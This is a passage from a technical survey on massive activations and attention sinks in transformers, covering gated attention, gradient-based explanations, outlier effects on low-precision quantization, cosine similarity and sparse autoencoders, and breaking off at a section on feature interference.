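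Some changes that lower the spike also raise perplexity. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues replaced each feed-forward block with a single linear layer, the largest activation fell to 688, but perplexity rose to 12.5. When they replaced the feed-forward blocks with more attention layers, the figures were 637 and 10.8. These changes also remove much of what a feed-forward block normally does, so the higher perplexity is weak evidence about whether the spike is useful.

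### Sinks without spikes

The sink ratio barely changed under sandwich normalisation and rose under Dynamic Tanh. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that attention sinks don't depend on massive activations, since heads can learn to use a different key.

The sandwich result is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers, because RMSNorm's output depends on the relative sizes of a vector's entries. If a token's other 4,095 entries all have size 1, RMSNorm turns a spike of 3,818 into 64.0 and a spike of 520 into 63.5. The attention block receives nearly the same vector in both cases, so the smaller spike could still produce the sink in the usual way. Even a spike of 92 would account for about two thirds of the vector's squared length.

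Dynamic Tanh is a cleaner test because it handles each coordinate separately, so a large value can't shrink the others and leave a nearly constant vector. A model with Dynamic Tanh still uses the first token as its sink. Shangwen Sun and colleagues say it does so through "alternative strategies", which they do not identify.

Because of this separation, engineers can reduce the range of values in the residual stream without removing attention heads' ability to switch off, and a model without spikes may still have the attention pattern that spikes usually support.

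### Small heads and gated attention

Other changes reduce spikes and sinks together. With heads of 8 dimensions instead of 128, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 291 and the sinks nearly disappeared, but perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3. Part of this increase comes from the smaller total size of the attention block. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues kept that total fixed by using 512 small heads, perplexity was 10.7 and the largest activation was 1,205. Small heads are therefore a poor way to remove outliers, although the higher perplexity may be unrelated to the missing sinks.

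Gated attention works better. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants and found that the best place for a gate was directly after the weighted sum of values. If $Y$ is a head's output and $X$ the normalised input at the same token, the gated output is

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ squashes each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A head with nothing to add can set its gate close to zero, so it no longer needs a sink to keep its output small.

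In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens, a separate gate for each coordinate lowered average perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. A single gate per head lowered it to 5.792 with only 1.6 million extra parameters. Spending 400 million parameters on more experts instead gave 5.964, so the extra capacity does not explain the improvement. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. (The sink ratio of 46.0 percent in the 7B baseline counts heads, so the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence.)

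Gates also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate raised the ordinary model's perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195, but the gated model's only from 7.288 to 7.325. The gated models also did better on texts longer than those in training, scoring more than 10 points higher on RULER, a long-context test. Zeroing spikes in trained hybrid models badly damages retrieval from long texts, but models trained with gates from the start don't seem to lose this ability.

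These gains may have little to do with the loss of sinks, so they don't show that sinks are harmful. Without a gate, a head multiplies the values by two matrices in a row, which is equivalent to a single linear map. The gate puts a non-linear step between the two matrices, and Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to that step.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of gate in the 7B experiments. Only those that respond to the token's current vector reduced the largest activation to a few hundred:

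| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Per coordinate, depends on current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Per head, depends on current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One for all heads, depends on current vector | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Per head, fixed | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Depends only on position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Depends only on the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

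A gate shared by all heads can't switch off one head and leave another on, which explains why many attention sinks remain. But the largest activation still falls to 316, so removing sinks can't be the only way that gates shrink spikes.

### Massive activations as gradient regulators

Chen, Lin and Yao offer an explanation based on how training sends gradients backwards through the model. In the forward direction, a token's attention weights determine how much it takes from each earlier value. In the backward direction, the same weights determine how much gradient it sends back to each one. If $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ pays to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$, the gradient at the value of token $s$ is

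$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the weights in a text of 1,000 tokens add up to 1,000. If a sink receives half of that total, its weight is 500, while the other tokens average about 0.5. Any component shared by the gradients from later tokens therefore adds up hundreds of times at the sink. Chen, Lin and Yao call this a gradient sink.

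In models with 0.1 to 9 billion parameters, the gradient at the normalised input to attention was typically 10 to 100 times as large at the first token as the average over the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the keys and especially the values. For the larger public models, the gradients were computed after training, so they may differ from those during the original training.

A massive activation can weaken this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. If $y$ is the output of RMSNorm, $r$ the root-mean-square size of its input $h$ and $\gamma$ the largest learned gain in absolute value, then

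$$\lVert\nabla_h L\rVert \le \frac{\gamma}{r}\,\lVert\nabla_y L\rVert$$

If one entry in a vector of 4,096 ones rises to 2,000, the upper limit on the gradient that passes back through RMSNorm falls 31-fold. Chen, Lin and Yao found that in their own models, the attention branch amplified gradients most where activations were largest, but RMSNorm also shrank them most there, and the total gradient in the stream changed little.

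If massive activations exist to weaken the gradients reaching the sink, then V-scale, a change to the value path that also weakens those gradients, should make them less necessary. In models of 0.1 and 1 billion parameters trained with V-scale, the first token's residual vector was much shorter than in ordinary models, the sinks remained, and validation loss was slightly lower. A control that altered only the backward pass, leaving the forward computation unchanged, had the same effect on massive activations and sinks, which is strong evidence for the role of gradients.

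On this account, sinks lead to spikes during training, although removing a spike from a trained model can remove the model's sinks. The two findings are compatible because heads first learn to favour the first token, the resulting gradients encourage a spike at that token, and the heads' queries then adapt to the key that the spike produces.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) applies the same reasoning to gated attention. A gate that scales down a later token's output also scales down the gradient that this token sends back to the sink, even if the attention weights stay the same. In Pythia-410M, gating reduced massive activations, attention concentration and the excess gradient at the values. This mechanism could explain why the shared gate in the 7B experiments removed most of the spike but left many sinks.

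One of the 7B experiments seems to contradict the gradient account, under which weaker sinks should produce a smaller spike. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues left the first 1,024 positions out of the training loss, sinks became rarer but the largest activation grew about tenfold. However, they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, which contain only positions excluded from the loss. The model may still have had strong sinks at the later positions that supplied the gradients.

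### What limits the size of a spike

The gradient account explains why a spike might grow but not why it stops growing. A spike larger than necessary weakens the gradient even further and makes almost no difference to the forward pass after normalisation. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, identify weight decay as the limit on growth.

They took a training run near the point where its activations were largest and continued it with and without weight decay. The median activation at the sink token kept rising without decay but fell by 11 percent with it, even though the learning rate stayed constant. The largest activation was noisier and levelled off instead of falling. Across runs with different decay settings $\lambda$, its peak was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so dividing $\lambda$ by 100 would make the peak about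 ten times as high.

This fits the 7B model trained without weight decay, whose largest activation was 12,275. That model had higher perplexity and fewer sinks than the baseline. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained the baseline on twice as many tokens, its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848, while perplexity improved to 9.5 and the sink ratio rose to 63.3 percent. A spike's size is therefore a poor measure of how much the model relies on it.

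McClendon and colleagues also tested whether the gradient depends on one special coordinate. They deleted large coordinates one at a time and multiplied the remaining size of the token's vector by the gradient. The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 whichever coordinate they deleted, so the gradient depends on the overall size of the vector. However, their model has only 51 million parameters, and several of its coordinates are of similar size, whereas in fully trained Pythia models a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. Which coordinates are largest also depends on chance, since three versions of Pythia-410M with different random seeds had no top-three coordinate in common.

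### The scratch and commitment test

Vemula tested a different version of the by-product view. An ordinary residual stream holds both working memory, which later blocks may overwrite, and the final answer. Massive activations may be how the model handles this conflict. If so, giving the answer its own protected store should make them unnecessary.

The test architecture, Ledger Residuals, keeps two vectors for each token. Blocks can write to and erase from the scratch vector $D$. They can only add to the commitment vector $C$, which is the only one that the model uses for its final prediction:

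$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

Here $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map that starts as the identity. Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters and compared them with ordinary ones at matched loss. The table shows the 290M results. The size ratio is the average magnitude of the largest coordinate divided by that of the median coordinate. Persistence is the share of layers in which the same coordinate is the largest, and start concentration is that coordinate's magnitude at the first token relative to all tokens.

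| Vector | Size ratio | Persistence | Start concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 28.3 | 92% | 1.01 |
| With query-key normalisation | 6.8 | 50% | 0.13 |
| Commitment vector | 7.0 | 58% | 3.36 |
| Commitment vector, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 96% | 4.69 |
| Scratch vector | 17.8 | 50% | 2.63 |

The protected vector still had an outlier, at coordinate 22 and concentrated on the first token. A stronger penalty on writing to $C$ made the outlier more persistent and more concentrated, but not larger. The 160M model gave a similar result, with a start concentration of 3.04. Vemula concludes that models rebuild the outlier wherever they read their answer from, which suggests that it has a function.

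A simpler explanation is that the commitment vector may just inherit its outlier from the scratch vector, and the model would have to learn to filter it out. The update adds a transformed copy of $D$ to $C$, and the scratch vector's outlier is also at coordinate 22. The experiment doesn't show that the final prediction needs the outlier.

The design also keeps the features that Shangwen Sun and colleagues think cause spikes. Blocks still read normalised input, write unnormalised output and use ungated attention. If they are right, an outlier should still appear in the scratch vector, so the test is evidence only against the idea that the conflict between working memory and answer causes outliers.

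The query-key-normalised model supports the view that outliers are a by-product. It had neither the large coordinate nor the concentration of attention on the first token, and its perplexity was in the same narrow range as the other models' (55.4 to 57.7). In the ordinary model, the outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it was closer to an outlier dimension than to a massive activation. Vemula trained each configuration only once. The 290M models also had higher perplexity than the 160M ones, at about 56 against 41, so they were probably less well trained for their size.

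### Robustness to small disturbances

Fahradyan and colleagues propose that large activations protect a network's predictions from small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Their argument starts from neurons that switch on when $w \cdot x + b$ rises above zero. The distance from an input $x$ to a neuron's switching point is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If one entry of $x$ is very large and the neuron's weight on it is large enough, this distance is large, so a small disturbance can't switch the neuron on or off. The network then behaves more simply around that input.

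In Pythia-1.4B, large activations, fewer nearby switching points and greater robustness emerged at similar times during training. Fahradyan and colleagues also zeroed the largest activations in trained models and attacked the token embeddings. Zeroing these activations reduced the share of predictions that survived the attack from 59.4 to 2.0 percent in their small GPT trained on Shakespeare, and from 6.6 to 1.0 percent in Pythia-160M. When they zeroed random activations in the small GPT instead, the share was 57.3 percent.

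Deleting the large values shows that these models' stability depends on them, but not that a model redesigned to avoid them would be less robust. The deletions also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy, and a damaged model may be easier to disturb for reasons unrelated to the proposed mechanism. Fahradyan and colleagues found the large values at every token in the GPT and Pythia models, so their results concern outlier dimensions more than massive activations at a few tokens.

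Their mathematical argument leaves out normalisation and attention. In a pre-norm model, RMSNorm fixes the length of each block's input, so a larger value in the stream can't keep moving that input further from the switching points. The larger value could still help by shrinking disturbances in the other coordinates, though it would also shrink useful features there. Testing whether removing outliers reduces robustness would require training a gated or sandwich-normalised model and attacking it alongside an ordinary one of equal quality.

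### What each study held fixed

Several of the apparent conflicts come from differences in what the researchers changed and what they kept the same.

| Study | Models | What changed | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shangwen Sun and colleagues | 7B | One setting or component per run | Data and the rest of the recipe |
| Qiu, Wang and colleagues | 15B with experts, 1.7B dense | Type and position of gate | Data; also total parameters in the dense models |
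| Chen, Lin and Yao | 0.1B and 1B | Gradients on the value path | Data, optimiser and model configuration |
| Vemula | 160M and 290M | Structure of the residual stream | Parameters, data, optimiser and token budget |
| McClendon and colleagues | 51M | Weight decay | Starting checkpoint, in the continued runs |
| Fahradyan and colleagues | Small networks and Pythia | Activations deleted after training | All weights |

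The 7B experiments come closest to measuring what is lost in a redesign. Their training recipe follows the one for Llama, a pre-norm model, so if it gives any design an advantage, that design is probably the baseline. The alternatives still matched the baseline's perplexity. But experiments with a fixed recipe can miss problems that appear at other settings, such as the loss of stability that Qiu, Wang and colleagues saw at higher learning rates.

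The V-scale experiments suggest that both sides of the dispute are partly right. Massive activations seem to serve a function in ordinary training, which is to weaken the gradients that collect at attention sinks. They are also replaceable, since they are much smaller in a model that weakens those gradients in another way, and that model trains about as well.

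## How do outliers distort low-precision arithmetic and measurements of representations?

Outliers can distort the tools people apply to a model, even when the outliers do no harm inside it. Low-precision arithmetic loses most of the detail in ordinary values when they share a scale with one very large value. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two vectors are, can depend on one to three coordinates out of hundreds. Sparse autoencoders can score almost perfectly on reconstruction while missing a third of the ordinary content. Changing the tool can usually correct much of this without retraining the model.

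### One scale for many values

Models usually run in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, which stores an exponent with every number, so 0.3 keeps its precision next to 60. Eight-bit integers have no exponent, and a whole group of values has to share one scale. The usual method divides the largest magnitude in the group into 127 equal steps and rounds each value to the nearest step:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max_j |x_j|}{127}, \qquad \hat{x}_j = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x_j}{\Delta}\right)$$

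If all the values lie between −1 and 1, the step is about 0.008 and 255 levels are available. Adding a single value of 60 to the group increases the step to about 0.47, so the ordinary values can only be rounded to −0.94, −0.47, 0, 0.47 or 0.94. With 4-bit integers, which have about seven steps on each side of zero, the step would be 8.6 and every ordinary value would be rounded to zero.

Dettmers gives an example with ten values, one of which is −67. After rounding, the three values closest to zero become zero, while −0.28, −0.29 and −0.38 all become −0.53. The average error is 0.12, compared with about 0.015 for vectors without an outlier.

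An outlier increases the rounding error of the values that share its scale. With a single scale for all tokens, a massive activation at the first token coarsens the values at every other token. Giving each token its own scale confines that error to the first token, but it doesn't help with an outlier dimension, which is large at most tokens. A separate scale for each coordinate would isolate the outlier dimension, but it doesn't suit the hardware, which computes each output by summing integer products over all coordinates and then restoring the scale. The products in a sum therefore need a common scale.

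SmoothQuant (2023) avoids this restriction by dividing each activation coordinate by a constant and multiplying the matching weights by the same constant. This leaves the output unchanged but makes the activations easier to quantize and the weights harder. *SignRot* (Gim, Kim et al., 2026) notes that such scaling handles massive activations poorly. A likely reason is that the constant applies to a coordinate at every token, while a massive activation occurs at only a few.

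### Computing outlier dimensions separately

*LLM.int8()* keeps the outlier dimensions out of the 8-bit calculation. It selects every coordinate that has a value above 6.0 at any token and multiplies those coordinates by their weights in 16-bit arithmetic. It handles all the other coordinates in 8 bits, with a separate scale for each token and each column of weights, and adds the two results. If $O$ is the set of outlier coordinates, $\hat{X}$ and $\hat{W}$ are the rounded values and $S$ restores the scales, the output is

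$$XW \approx \sum_{j \in O} X_j W_j + S \cdot \sum_{j \notin O} \hat{X}_j \hat{W}_j$$

This selection rule is looser than the same paper's three-part definition of an outlier, because one large value at one token is enough for selection. The method therefore also covers massive activations.

The table shows perplexity on C4 for the Fairseq models.

| Arithmetic | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
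|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| 8-bit, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| 8-bit, scale per token and weight column | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| LLM.int8() | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Separating the outliers removes all the damage in the 13B model. The paper focuses on how ordinary 8-bit methods fail in large models, but the worst result in the table is for the smallest model, whose perplexity more than triples with a single scale.

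The extra memory is only about 0.1 percent, because models of up to 13 billion parameters have at most seven outlier dimensions. Speed is the main drawback. *G$^2$PTQ* (2026) describes the accuracy as nearly lossless but notes that mixing precisions often slows a model down. In the related case of unusually large weights, *FlashQuant* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the two multiplications, which each load the same activations and write separate partial results to memory.

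Newer methods apply the same idea at lower precision. *MXSens* (2026) converts most of Llama-2-7B to 4 bits and keeps the 32 most sensitive columns of each layer at higher precision. Storing those columns in 8 bits instead of 6 cut the perplexity error from 0.5 to 0.3 and added only about 0.005 bits to the average width. *OSC* (2026) has the hardware separate outliers in a fixed pattern, which is possible because they stay in a small set of coordinates from token to token. For inputs to the second feed-forward matrix, *OSC* falls back to an 8-bit floating-point format.

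### Spreading the outlier by rotation

Rotation methods keep every coordinate at low precision but first spread the outlier across all of them. QuaRot (Ashkboos et al.) rotates the activations before rounding them and rotates the weights to match. The rotation is usually a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$. In a vector of $d = 4{,}096$ entries, an outlier of 60 then adds only $\pm 60/64 \approx \pm 0.94$ to each coordinate. If the other values have a root-mean-square size of 0.5, the largest rotated value is around 3, and the 8-bit rounding step falls from 0.47 to about 0.02. In exact arithmetic the rotation doesn't change the output, so the damage comes from the number format rather than the model's use of the outlier.

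Several outliers can still add up at one coordinate after the rotation. Six outliers of 60 could produce a value of 5.6 there in the worst case, but with random signs the value is typically about 2.3. *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (2026) gives this as a reason to randomise the signs in the rotation. In practice, *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) found that Hadamard rotations suppressed outliers at every sampled token in Llama 3 and Qwen3.

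Massive activations are harder to spread out with a rotation. Gim and colleagues studied the inputs to the last matrix of a feed-forward block. In layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, one of these 11,008 values is 1,510 at a token with a massive activation. A Hadamard rotation turns it into $\pm 1{,}510/\sqrt{11{,}008} \approx \pm 14.4$ in every dimension, while the other values add variation with a standard deviation of about 0.55. The rotated values therefore form two narrow clusters around 14.4 and −14.4. If each cluster extends four standard deviations either side of its center, 4-bit arithmetic has to cover a range of about 33 with 16 levels, which gives a step of 2.2 and leaves most of the levels in the empty gap between the clusters.

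SignRot flips the signs of half the rotated coordinates so that both clusters lie around 14.4. The values then span only about 4.4, and the quantisation step falls to about 0.3. This requires asymmetric quantisation, in which the number format can shift its range away from zero.

The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 for 4-bit versions of two models. SpinQuant and DartQuant learn some of their rotations, while QuaRot's are random.

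| Method | LLaMA2-7B | with SignRot | LLaMA3-70B | with SignRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 5.47 | – | 2.86 | – |
| QuaRot | 6.10 | 6.09 | 6.60 | 5.88 |
| SpinQuant | 6.08 | 6.09 | 6.38 | 5.45 |
| DartQuant | 5.97 | 5.94 | 4.93 | 4.86 |

More than half of QuaRot's improvement on LLaMA3-70B comes from the shifted range alone, which lowers perplexity to 6.16 without sign flips. In LLaMA2-7B, the sign flips made almost no difference over ten runs. In the comparison by Gim and colleagues, SpinQuant, which learns its rotations, has an average accuracy at most 2.2 points above QuaRot's, while *PolarQuant* (2026) credits SpinQuant with gains of up to 16 points on standard tasks. Spreading the outliers does not solve every problem at 4-bit precision, since even the best 4-bit version of LLaMA3-70B has a perplexity 70 percent above the original's.

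### Cosine similarity

Researchers often compare two tokens by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The vectors $u = (62, 1, -1, 1)$ and $v = (60, -1, 1, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.998, even though their last three coordinates are exact opposites, because the first coordinate dominates the dot product.

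Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this effect in four 12-layer models with 768 coordinates. They sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average similarity. Because a large constant coordinate could raise every similarity equally without changing the ranking of pairs, they also removed the coordinates that contributed most and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining ones explained.

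| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | Variation explained without top coordinate | Variation explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12% | 15% |

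The transformers' similarities came mostly from one to three coordinates, which Timkey and van Schijndel call rogue dimensions. In two older models with one fixed vector per word, no coordinate contributed more than about 11 percent of the similarity.

These coordinates did not influence the models' predictions to the same degree. Setting them to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. This is consistent with the severe damage from deleting outliers throughout a model, because a coordinate that earlier layers depend on may have little effect in the last one.

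The remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean $\mu_i$ over a collection of texts and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

If the first coordinate in the example has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 2, and the others have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, standardizing each coordinate gives the vectors $(1, 1, -1, 1)$ and $(0, -1, 1, -1)$. Their cosine similarity drops from 0.998 to −0.87.

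Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardising on four sets of human judgments of word similarity. It brought the models' similarities closer to the human ones in almost every layer, except for early layers of BERT. After standardising, the last layers did about as well as the middle layers, although earlier studies had concluded that the last layers represent word meaning poorly. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary a lot.

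### The training loss of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction, or latent, matches one feature of the model. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$ between the vector and its reconstruction, which gives long vectors far more weight than short ones.

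In the earlier example of a 1,000-token text with one very long vector, the first token accounts for 98.9 percent of the total squared length. An SAE could reconstruct that token perfectly, output zero for all the others and still appear to capture 98.9 percent of the activations.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect in ten language models. In the middle layers, 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. If that direction has a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the error on everything else is

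$$\text{error outside the direction} \approx \frac{\text{reported error}}{1 - w}$$

If the main direction holds 99.9 percent of the variance, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a reported error of 0.03 percent of the total variance misses 30 percent of the variance outside that direction. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction.

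The large direction also makes the learned latents less reliable. An SAE can represent a signal $(M, 0)$ with one latent along $(1, 0)$, or with two latents along $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ whose second coordinates cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, and the one an SAE learns depends on its random initialization. Deleting one latent of the pair breaks the cancellation and leaves a large error, so each looks very important when judged by the effect of deleting it. When Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE with a different seed, only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 most important latents reappeared in the five worst-affected models, compared with 47 to 63 percent of all latents.

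In affected models, removing the main direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction raised the share of important latents that reappeared to between 73 and 99.5 percent. In GPT-2, a penalty on the size of the latents' activations had the same effect, because it penalizes the pair in the example, with a total strength of $1.25M$, more than the single latent, with a strength of $M$.

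### Excluding or normalising tokens

SAE developers handle long vectors in different ways. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, leaves out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. It also divides all activations by one fixed number, which does not change how much one token counts relative to another. *Llama Scope* (2024) rescales every token's vector to length $\sqrt{d}$ and computes the loss on that scale, so a spike token counts no more than any other. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) does the same and restores the original length after reconstruction.

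Excluding the first token removes most of the distortion only if the massive activations are mostly at that token. Delisle and Tan found that it cut the main direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Differences in vector length also cause problems for SAEs beyond the few spike tokens. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that a standard SAE reconstructs the longest quarter of token vectors poorly. A latent's activation grows with the length of the input vector, so long vectors activate many latents at once. The standard SAE learned 55,789 latents that an SAE scoring latents by cosine did not. These latents responded mostly to length, and 86 percent of their activations fell on the longest quarter of tokens.

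A coordinate that is large and nearly constant causes another problem, which Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced to the start of training. If a coordinate is always about 1,000, a latent with a starting weight of −0.01 on it receives −10 from that coordinate on every input and may never activate. The severity depends on $\gamma$, the length of the mean activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For 100,000 samples, the predicted share of latents that never rise above zero is

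$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives almost none at $\gamma = 1$, 20 percent at 5 and 39 percent at 15. Subtracting the mean first removes the problem. It is mostly a mild one in language models, all of which allowed Simon and colleagues to train SAEs without dead latents, but with the same settings 72 percent of latents were dead in the protein model AlphaFold3.

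### Dense latents

Most SAE latents are supposed to be active on few tokens, but some are active on 10 to 50 percent of them. These dense latents could be artifacts of the training method or signals that the model carries at most tokens. Xiaoqing Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied this question in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), mainly using the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

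Dense latents tend to come in antipodal pairs, which point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to cover both ends of one line. A pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two latents' reading directions multiplied by that of their writing directions, so a perfect pair scores 1. Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens had a partner with a score above 0.9.

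One experiment tested whether SAE training creates the dense latents by setting the activations to zero in the space spanned by a layer-25 SAE's dense latents, then training a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The dense signals must therefore already be in the residual stream, but the experiment doesn't show that they mean anything, because a massive activation would give the same result.

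The evidence that latents are meaningful comes from how particular ones behave. Some track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. Others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words, or raise the scores of next tokens that begin with a certain letter. In the middle layers, some pairs seem to track the current topic. Strengthening one latent in such a pair moved the generated text towards the matching topic in that passage, but the same latent represented other topics in other passages.

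Two groups of dense latents are closer to the large features in the rest of the model. At layer 25, about 40 percent of the dense latents read substantially from directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Deleting one of these latents lowered the entropy of the predictions. The effect was much smaller when the RMSNorm divisor was held fixed, as with entropy neurons. Another antipodal pair reconstructs most of the first principal component. Delisle and Tan also found two latents closely aligned with that component in their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

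Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Penalising all dense latents during training could remove real signals, but researchers still need evidence for each one before treating it as a feature.

### Checks for new measurements

Researchers can report a measurement both with and without spike tokens. Finding these tokens by the size of their vectors in each layer is safer than finding them by position, because full stops and line breaks can spike too. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of spike tokens point in nearly the same direction after the step-up block. Comparing these vectors therefore reveals little about the tokens' meaning. Researchers should exclude the tokens only from the analysis, because deleting them from the text or setting their large values to zero would change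 what the model computes at the other tokens.

Listing each coordinate's contribution to a similarity or distance shows whether a few coordinates dominate. If they do, the comparison needs repeating without them or after standardising. A large feature spread over many coordinates would not appear in this list, so the share of variance along the first principal component is also worth reporting.

Comparing raw activations with normalised ones shows whether a large value still dominates the next block's input. The division in RMSNorm does not affect cosine similarity, because it changes only the length of each vector, but the learned gains can change the similarity greatly. If the first coordinate in the two-vector example had a gain of 0.004, like the smallest one that Qiu and colleagues found at an outlier dimension, and the others had a gain of 1, the similarity would fall from 0.998 to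 −0.96.

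## How is interference between features defined and measured?

Most measures of interference start from the angle between two feature directions. The angle shows how much two features could interfere, but the error also depends on how strong the features are, how often they are active together and how later computation uses them. Strength matters most for large features, since a feature of size 2,000 can cause interference larger than an ordinary feature's own signal even when their directions are almost at right angles. Overlap can also be useful, because a network can arrange correlated features so that each helps reconstruct the other.

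### Dot products and feature dimensionality

Much of this work builds on the small network in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input is a list of $n$ feature strengths $f_1, \dots, f_n$, most of them zero. The network squeezes them into a vector $h$ with only $d$ entries, using one direction $w_j$ per feature, and then tries to recover each strength along the same direction:

$$h = \sum_j f_j\,w_j, \qquad \hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

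ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and $b_i$ is a learned constant. Before the constant and the ReLU, the reading for feature $i$ is

$$w_i \cdot h = \lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,f_j$$

The first term is the signal and the second is the interference. The simplest measure of interference is therefore the dot product $w_i \cdot w_j$ for each pair of features.

Suppose that five features share two dimensions, with directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. Each direction has a cosine of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two. The summed squared interference for each feature is

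$$2(0.309)^2 + 2(-0.809)^2 = 1.5$$

Feature dimensionality turns this sum into a share of the available space:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. In the pentagon, $D_i = 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4$, so the five features together use exactly two dimensions. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1.

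*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the lower limit on the total squared overlap between $n$ unit directions in $d$ dimensions as $n(n-d)/d$. For five features in a plane, the smallest possible total is 7.5, an average of 1.5 per feature.

Feature dimensionality ignores the sign of the overlap. If two unit features share a single dimension, $D_i$ is 0.5 whether they point the same way (a cosine of 1) or opposite ways (a cosine of −1). No decoder can determine which feature is active if they point the same way, but if they point opposite ways, the sign of the value shows which one is active, and decoding fails only when both are.

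A signed sum of the overlaps has a different limitation, because it can't distinguish an opposite pair from several features that overlap in a more complicated way. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) uses this sum in toy networks and treats −1 as the mark of an opposite pair, the least harmful arrangement. But the pentagon also gives $2(0.309) - 2(0.809) = -1$, as does any set of unit directions that add up to zero.

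### How the decoder changes the error

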